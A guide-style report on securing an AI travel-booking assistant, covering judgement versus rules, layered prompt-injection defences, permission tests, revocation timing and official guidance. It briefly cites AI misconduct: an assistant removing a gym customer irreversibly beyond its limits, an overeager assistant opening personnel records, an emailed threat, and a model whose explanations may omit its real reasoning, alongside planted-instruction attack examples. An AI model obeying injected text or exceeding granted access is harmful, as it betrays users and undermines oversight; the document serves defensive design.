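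### Judgement where rules run out

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to use judgement in cases that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, which means working out what people want and value, and using judgement when this is unclear.

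The main argument, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, is that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate, where they most need its abilities, but a model that privately decides what they "really" want takes the decision away from them. Under the Model Spec, the model should point out what the user may have overlooked and then let the user decide.

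In one example from the document, a user asks for chicken pad Thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy before it orders. Ordering without mentioning the allergy and adding the note without asking are both mistakes. A $20 spending limit would allow all three responses. Similarly, a travel assistant with good judgement might warn that three directors' bookings could reveal a secret takeover, even if nobody had written a rule about takeovers.

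Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on character. It explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The best evidence for this approach comes from the training experiments, in which explaining the reasons for good conduct improved behaviour much more than examples alone.

One objection is that these documents describe the companies' goals rather than their results. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. thezvi also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases.

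It is also hard to tell what judgement a model has learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen. A model that answers familiar questions well may therefore still answer new ones badly.

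Neither company presents a model's judgement as a replacement for limits. Under the Model Spec, models should support human oversight and should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. But under the October version, users can explicitly override its guidance on side effects, which thezvi says previously had the highest level of authority. An employee who tells the assistant to get a room "whatever it does to anyone else's booking" might therefore make it less cautious. The ban on cancelling colleagues' trips belongs in the policy check, where the employee can't change it.

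### Several layers of defence

Kurakin and colleagues, who research prompt injection at Google DeepMind, take a position between these two. They conclude that companies should perhaps not rely only on hardening the model and should put several layers of defence around it, because attackers improve too, as the researchers found when they tested Gemini 4 Argon.

They also think a model should ignore an outsider's unrelated instructions, even harmless-looking ones. A model that refuses only obvious crimes could still carry out each step of the ransomware example. If it ignores every unrelated instruction, an attacker can't get it to carry out the sequence, and nobody has to predict which sequences are dangerous.

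That standard can be hard to apply, because agents often need to follow instructions they find during a task. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the difference between a useful instruction and an attack depends on where the text came from and how much it changes the task. For example, a hotel's email might say that reception closes at 10 pm and that late guests should request a door code, in which case the assistant should request one. Software can check that the message came through the booking service, but deciding whether the request belongs to the task takes some judgement.

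Extra layers of defense don't help much when they all look for attacks and the harm doesn't come from one. For example, if an assistant picks an overpriced hotel because it compares rooms badly, a filter for text planted by an attacker finds nothing, and a spending limit doesn't block the booking because the price is within it.

### Where the positions conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because each group has different harms in mind. Rittenhouse and Johnson are mainly concerned with access that a company can define in advance, such as who may see which record. Kurakin and colleagues study attackers. The Model Spec and the constitution must also cover those problems, but their case for judgement is strongest when the user's request leaves something out. A company can accept each group's advice for the kind of harm it addresses.

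Rules and the model's judgement do conflict over cases that the rules fail to anticipate. One example is the airport hotel in Schönefeld, which the policy check blocked because it was just outside Berlin. Designers who choose default denial accept such errors. If the design relied on judgement instead, the model could decide that Schönefeld was close enough, and it would usually be right. But a model that had been misled could also approve a fraudster's hotel on the same grounds.

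The company should decide such cases by how much a mistake would cost. If the booking is refundable, the company could let the model propose Schönefeld and have the employee change the city on the form with one click. This uses the model's judgement without letting the model widen its own permissions. For a bank transfer, the company should keep the fixed rule, because a few delayed payments cost much less than one large theft.

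The other conflict is over how much a model's training should count when deciding what access to grant. Rittenhouse and Johnson would not count it at all. That is too strict for permitted actions, as the hotel bookings show, but it is a good rule for any harm that a limit could prevent. A company that grants wider access because the model is well trained relies on that training carrying over to the company's own work, and Lindsey's assessment is a reason to doubt that it will.

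### Choosing a safeguard for each harm

For each harm that the assistant could do with its permissions, the company can ask these questions in order:

1. Can a rule recognise the harm from the call and its context, using only information the model doesn't control? If so, write the rule.
2. Can the assistant do its job without the permission? If so, remove it.
3. Would a narrower task make the harm impossible, or easy for a rule to recognise? If so, narrow the task.
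4. Does the harm come in many small pieces, so that checking some of the results would reveal it before it became expensive? If so, check a sample.

Whatever remains depends on training. If the company couldn't afford that harm even occasionally, a person should do that part of the work.

| Harm | Can a rule recognise it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A room above the price limit | Yes | Block the booking |
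| Cancelling a room before its replacement is confirmed | Yes, if the gateway remembers earlier calls | Require the new booking first |
| An overpriced room within the limit | Rarely, from one booking | A shortlist made by ordinary software, plus samples |
| A misleading message to a hotel | No, if the model writes freely | Fixed messages filled in from a form |
| Bookings that reveal a secret deal | No, unless someone marks the trip as confidential | Let a person book those trips |
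| A threat in an email | Not reliably | No permission to send free text |

The message about Maria Lopez shows how narrowing a task can help. The assistant could choose a fixed message called "late arrival" instead of writing its own. The gateway could fill in the name, booking number and new date from a form that Lopez confirmed. The hotel would read, "Ms Lopez will arrive on 9 December. Please keep the room." The assistant could still choose the wrong message, but a rule could check that the new date falls within the stay. An unusual request, such as one for a cot, would need another fixed message or an employee to write it.

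Sampling suits the overpriced rooms. If checkers look at a share s of all bookings and recognise a bad one with probability d, the chance that they find at least one of k bad bookings is about

1 − (1 − s × d)^k

Suppose 40 of the 2,000 bookings in a month are clearly overpriced, and the company checks 5% of all bookings. If checkers recognise half of the overpriced bookings they see, they have a 64% chance of catching at least one that month and a 95% chance within three months. At five minutes per booking and $60 an hour, the checks cost about $500 a month. Checking at the same rate would have a 2.5% chance of catching a single misleading message, and the hotel might already have sold the room by then.

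Checkers should compare each booking with the other offers available at the time, which the company already keeps on record for disputes. The assistant's explanation is less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its explanation may leave out what led to the choice.

An agent that answers a whole company's email is much harder to secure than the travel assistant. It can't do its job without reading private messages, and fixed replies would cover only part of the work. Checking a sample of sent emails would reveal a threat only after it had arrived. The company can have the agent write drafts for people to send, but those people may stop reading closely after the first few hundred. If the company lets the agent send mail unreviewed, it depends mostly on training to prevent the kind of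 message that Kyle received.

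## Testing the permissions and keeping them narrow

The travel assistant's narrow tokens, policy check, spending caps and undo period so far exist only in the design. A mistyped rule or a forgotten route to the booking service could make any of them useless without anyone noticing. Before employees use the assistant, the company should try forbidden calls, run both ordinary tasks and tasks with planted instructions, and withdraw the assistant's access to see how soon it stops working.

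### Making forbidden calls without the model

A short script can test the permissions without a model by using the assistant's own credentials to try the calls that the assistant should never be able to make. Each forbidden call needs to be paired with a permitted call that differs in one detail, because the service may reject a call for a typing error or an expired token rather than for lack of permission.

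| Forbidden call | Permitted twin | What it means if the forbidden call succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Book a room for $600.01 | Book it for $600 | Nothing enforces the price limit |
| Cancel a colleague's booking | Cancel the employee's own | The gateway doesn't check whose booking it is |
| Make a second booking with a token for one trip | Make the first | Nothing counts the bookings |
| Send a booking straight to the booking service | Send it through the gateway | The assistant can bypass the rules |
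| Use an approval after the employee withdraws it | Use it before | The gateway relies on an old answer |

The script should use test accounts, since a forbidden call will do real damage if the limit is broken.

Testers can also get ideas for calls to try from incidents elsewhere. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The gym could have found the second weakness by logging in as one member and trying to remove another from a waiting list.

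This test gives firmer evidence than any test of a model's behaviour, because a rule engine returns the same result for the same call every time. If the gateway allows $600 and blocks $600.01, it will also block $900, whatever an attacker writes. By the rule of three, a model that resists 1,000 independent attacks could still fail 0.3% of the time, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often. The company also has to repeat the model's tests whenever it changes the model, but it doesn't have to retest the gateway.

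But the script tests only the calls and routes that someone thought of. A test of Railway's dashboard alone, for example, would have missed the unprotected route through its API. The company should try every harmful action in its access inventory by every route, including from inside the sandbox and with a helper agent's token. To test limits on totals, the script should also repeatedly send several calls at once.

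### Running tasks with and without attacks

Tests with planted instructions show how the model and the limits work together. Surapani and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which calls each task authorises. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of unread mail, and one of the ten messages contains an instruction to forward the thread to an attacker. The agent should be able to read all ten messages, but the forward should fail and the log should record the attempt.

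The company can run each of these tasks once with the real model and once with a simple program that obeys every planted instruction. The second run shows how much the limits achieve if training fails completely. The program will still do some harm through permitted actions, such as booking whichever approved hotel the attacker chose. The company should list those harms separately, because only the model can prevent them.

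Testing the agent on ordinary tasks shows how often the limits block legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always omit this rate. The tasks should include awkward ones, such as an airport hotel outside the city or a trip whose dates change halfway through. If the limits wrongly block 3 of 300 tasks, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%, which would mean about 52 wrongly blocked bookings a month.

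### Timing a revocation

Time to revoke is the time between someone withdrawing access and the last call that succeeds. Surapani and colleagues describe a test in which a user gives an agent an hour to query a database and withdraws permission after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent saved its credentials. The test should also include a query that is already running when the user withdraws permission.

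For the travel assistant, the script can send two harmless calls every second, one through the gateway and one straight to the booking service with a copied token. The copied token may keep working until it expires, which takes at most ten minutes.

Fast revocation helps only after somebody notices a problem. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey by Trellix, a security company, in which 600 security chiefs estimated that their companies take about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Most of those incidents involved people, not AI. If the travel company were equally slow, the 15 hours could include midnight, when the $80,000 daily limit resets, and the company could lose $160,000. An alert for unusual spending would reduce that possible loss far more than cutting the time to revoke from ten minutes to one.

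### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Unused permissions | (Permissions granted − permissions used) ÷ permissions granted | One unused permission may be more dangerous than all the others |
| Attacks prevented | 1 − (successes with the limits ÷ successes without them) | The attacks may be weak |
| Wrongful blocks | Legitimate tasks blocked ÷ legitimate tasks tried | The tasks may be too easy |
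| Delay | Extra time per task | A few tasks may take much longer than average |
| Prompts per task | Approval requests ÷ tasks | The agent may be doing risky things without asking |
| Time to revoke | Time of the last successful call − time of withdrawal | Nobody may notice the problem for hours |

For example, if 40 of 200 attacks succeed without the limits and 2 succeed with them, the limits reduce successful attacks by 95%. Both runs must use the same attacks and model.

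The delay from permission checks matters more for agents that make many calls. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a full policy decision may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, ten calls add only one second to a hotel booking. An agent that makes 300 calls would take 30 seconds longer, and its developers might be tempted to save time by reusing old decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that an attacker can exploit such a stale "allow" decision.

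### Why permissions widen

These tests need to be repeated because agents tend to gain permissions over time. When a task fails because a permission is missing, someone grants it and forgets to remove it later. If the travel company adds two permissions a month and needs one of them for only a week, the assistant will have 12 leftover permissions after a year.

An agent can also gain abilities without anyone editing its rules. For example, the owner of a calendar tool may add a function that sends invitations, so an agent that could only read can now write to strangers. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift and recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes what one does.

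Most companies don't seem to keep their agents' permissions narrow. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, commissioned by the security company Cequence. Although 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The others relied on broad standing permissions, which some never reviewed, according to Cequence.

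A larger survey, from October 2026, suggests that many companies don't treat written permissions as a main safeguard. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that 1,100 IT and security decision-makers named their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which made it the least common answer. Guardrails built into the AI, containment from outside it, and human oversight all ranked near the top. Yet most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat.

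Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for containing attacks, says companies give new agents broad access because it is hard to say what an agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. He says they plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes." This is his opinion, not a finding of the survey. The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor, but it is probably Illumio, the only company quoted.

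The ranking also makes written lists of permitted actions look more neglected than they are, because respondents could pick only two controls, and some who chose outside containment may well use such lists to provide it. The answers about oversight are more worrying. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Without a full record of those actions, a company can't tell which permissions its agent uses.

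### Narrowing permissions from logs

A log of actual use can help reverse the growth. AWS recommends this procedure for agents that run in its cloud:

1. A tool called IAM Access Analyzer reads the logs of what the agent did and drafts rules that cover only those actions.
2. The company adds the separate ceiling on permissions described earlier.
3. The agent works with temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and cover one task.
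4. Further conditions restrict where and when the credentials work, for example only from the company's own network.
5. If a task needs more access, the agent gets it for that operation only, and software then removes it.
6. Every quarter, the company looks for permissions that have gone unused or crept back.

The travel company could do the same with its gateway's logs. Someone still has to read the draft rules, because a log records everything the assistant did, including anything it shouldn't have done. If an overeager assistant opened personnel records in March, rules drafted from March's log would allow it to do so again. And if the log records only the names of tools, the resulting rule would allow the assistant to cancel any trip, not just the employee's own.

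Pruning can go too far as well. If an average task needs a permission with probability f, the chance that it never appears in a log of n tasks is

(1 − f)^n

Suppose one task in 3,000 involves rebooking an employee stranded halfway through a journey. A quarter's log covers 6,000 tasks, so there is a 13.5% chance it contains no such case. Seasonal work is easier to miss. If the company makes group bookings only for a conference each January, a log from April to June won't include one, however many tasks it covers.

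The company can remove an unused permission straight away if a day without it would only be inconvenient. If its absence could strand someone, the company should remove it from the assistant's everyday access but let on-call staff switch it on for an hour. Staff should practise doing this before they need to. The company should take particular care with permissions to reverse mistakes, such as cancelling a wrong booking, because they go unused when everything works.

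### Seven requirements and a gap

In their September 2026 review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorising agents. They offer the list for criticism rather than as a standard, but it makes a useful checklist.

| Requirement | Question for the company | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Can we trace every call to the person who asked for it? | Yes, the token names the employee and the assistant |
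| Explicit delegation | Does a record state what the agent may do, for whom and until when? | Yes, the form and the token |
| Narrowing | Does a helper agent always get no more authority than the agent that called it? | Yes, if the issuer checks each new token |
| Limits on combined actions | Does anything limit what the agent can learn or do by combining permitted calls? | **Only partly** |
| Expiry | Does access end when the task ends or the user cancels it? | Within ten minutes |
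| Enforcement | Does software outside the model check every call? | Yes, if no route bypasses the gateway |
| Reliable records | Can an investigator reconstruct each action from logs the agent can't alter? | Yes, if the logs are out of its reach |

The review found the largest gap in limits on combined actions. Of ten kinds of safeguard, including OAuth, sandboxes and access rules, eight did nothing to meet this requirement. The other two, labels that track data and signed records of where an action came from, partly met it. Two of the review's authors assigned these ratings. The ratings cover only published work, so an unpublished system might do better.

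The travel assistant has the same gap. Its spending totals add up purchases, and its data labels control where a passport number can go, but neither prevents someone from inferring a takeover from three directors' bookings.

Surapani and colleagues advise companies to look for pairs of permitted tools that together disclose more than the task requires. Ten tools make 45 pairs, which someone could review in an afternoon. But this review would miss the directors' trips because they involve one booking tool used three times, so a person should still book them.

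### Official guidance

Most official advice agrees, though much of it is unfinished and none of the guidance below is binding. American agencies now call AI "super intelligence" or "SI" under a September 2026 executive order, so some titles seem to be about more advanced systems.

The most complete guidance for companies that use agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, released it on 1 May with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They advise companies to:

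- check identity and authority again for every request
- require fresh credentials for high-impact actions
- stop agents from changing their own privileges
- log and audit changes in privileges
- let the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must approve

The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out a travel assistant that handles passport numbers and makes payments. To follow this advice, the company could limit the assistant to searches and free holds at first, then add payments as evidence builds up. This fits the agencies' advice to increase access in phases.

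NIST, the American standards institute, is still developing its guidance. In February, NIST (2026) asked organisations how they identify and authorise agents. On 27 October it published ten principles, described in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what an agent may do should be separate from what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current technology can't yet meet every principle. Its detailed practice guide is still to come, and so, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, are versions of its standard security controls for single agents and groups of agents.

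NIST also warns against relying on approval prompts. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that an August NIST post describes a "flight plan" as an alternative. Under this plan, people approve a range of actions in advance, and the system stops an agent that goes outside that range. The employee's travel form serves much the same purpose.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for incidents in which agents break their limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should test their controls before deployment and confirm that monitoring and shutdown work before restarting an agent. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate powerful agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they don't count prompt injection as a control incident,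 because the agent was following someone's instructions. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the recommended monitoring omits tokens and OAuth grants, which deployed agents use to act.

OWASP has published a separate list of the ten main risks for agent applications in 2026, which the six agencies recommend as further reading. OWASP's advice on excessive agency, described earlier, matches the agencies' advice.

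### The travel assistant's acceptance sheet

The results in this sheet are invented, and the pass marks suit this company's volume and losses.

| Check | Pass mark | First result | When to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 forbidden calls | All fail and appear in the log; all permitted twins succeed | 59 failed: **not passed** | Daily, and after any change to a rule, tool or service |
| 200 attacks on the obedient program | No forbidden action succeeds | None; 30 attacks succeeded through permitted actions | After any change to a rule or tool |
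| The same attacks on the real model | At most 2 do any harm | 1 | After any change to the model, prompt or tools |
| 300 ordinary tasks | At most 6 wrongly blocked (2%) | 9: **not passed** | After any change to a rule or the model |
| Delay | At most 2 seconds per booking | 1 second | With the ordinary tasks |
| Approval prompts | At most 0.15 per task | 0.1 | Monthly, from the logs |
| Time to revoke | 1 minute at the gateway; 10 minutes for a copied token | 20 seconds; 9 minutes 40 seconds | Monthly |
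| Unused permissions | At most 10%, and none that can pay, send or delete without a written reason | Not known until there are three months of logs | Quarterly |

To pass, the permissions have to block every forbidden call, because anyone who finds a broken rule can exploit it repeatedly. The other pass marks depend on how many errors the company can handle. A 2% rate of wrongful blocks would leave staff with about 40 bookings a month to handle by hand.

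The forbidden call that succeeded was a second booking, sent at the same moment as the first and with the same token. The gateway checked the booking count for both requests before recording either one. The developers should make the gateway reserve each booking against the token's limit before forwarding the request, then repeat the simultaneous calls at least 1,000 times, because the fault depends on timing.

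Five of the nine wrongly blocked tasks involved hotels just outside the city, like the one in Schönefeld. Replacing the city's name with a maximum distance of 25 km from its centre would fix those five and leave four wrongful blocks, or 1.3%. Because this loosens a rule, the company has to run all the forbidden calls again and add one for a hotel 26 km away.
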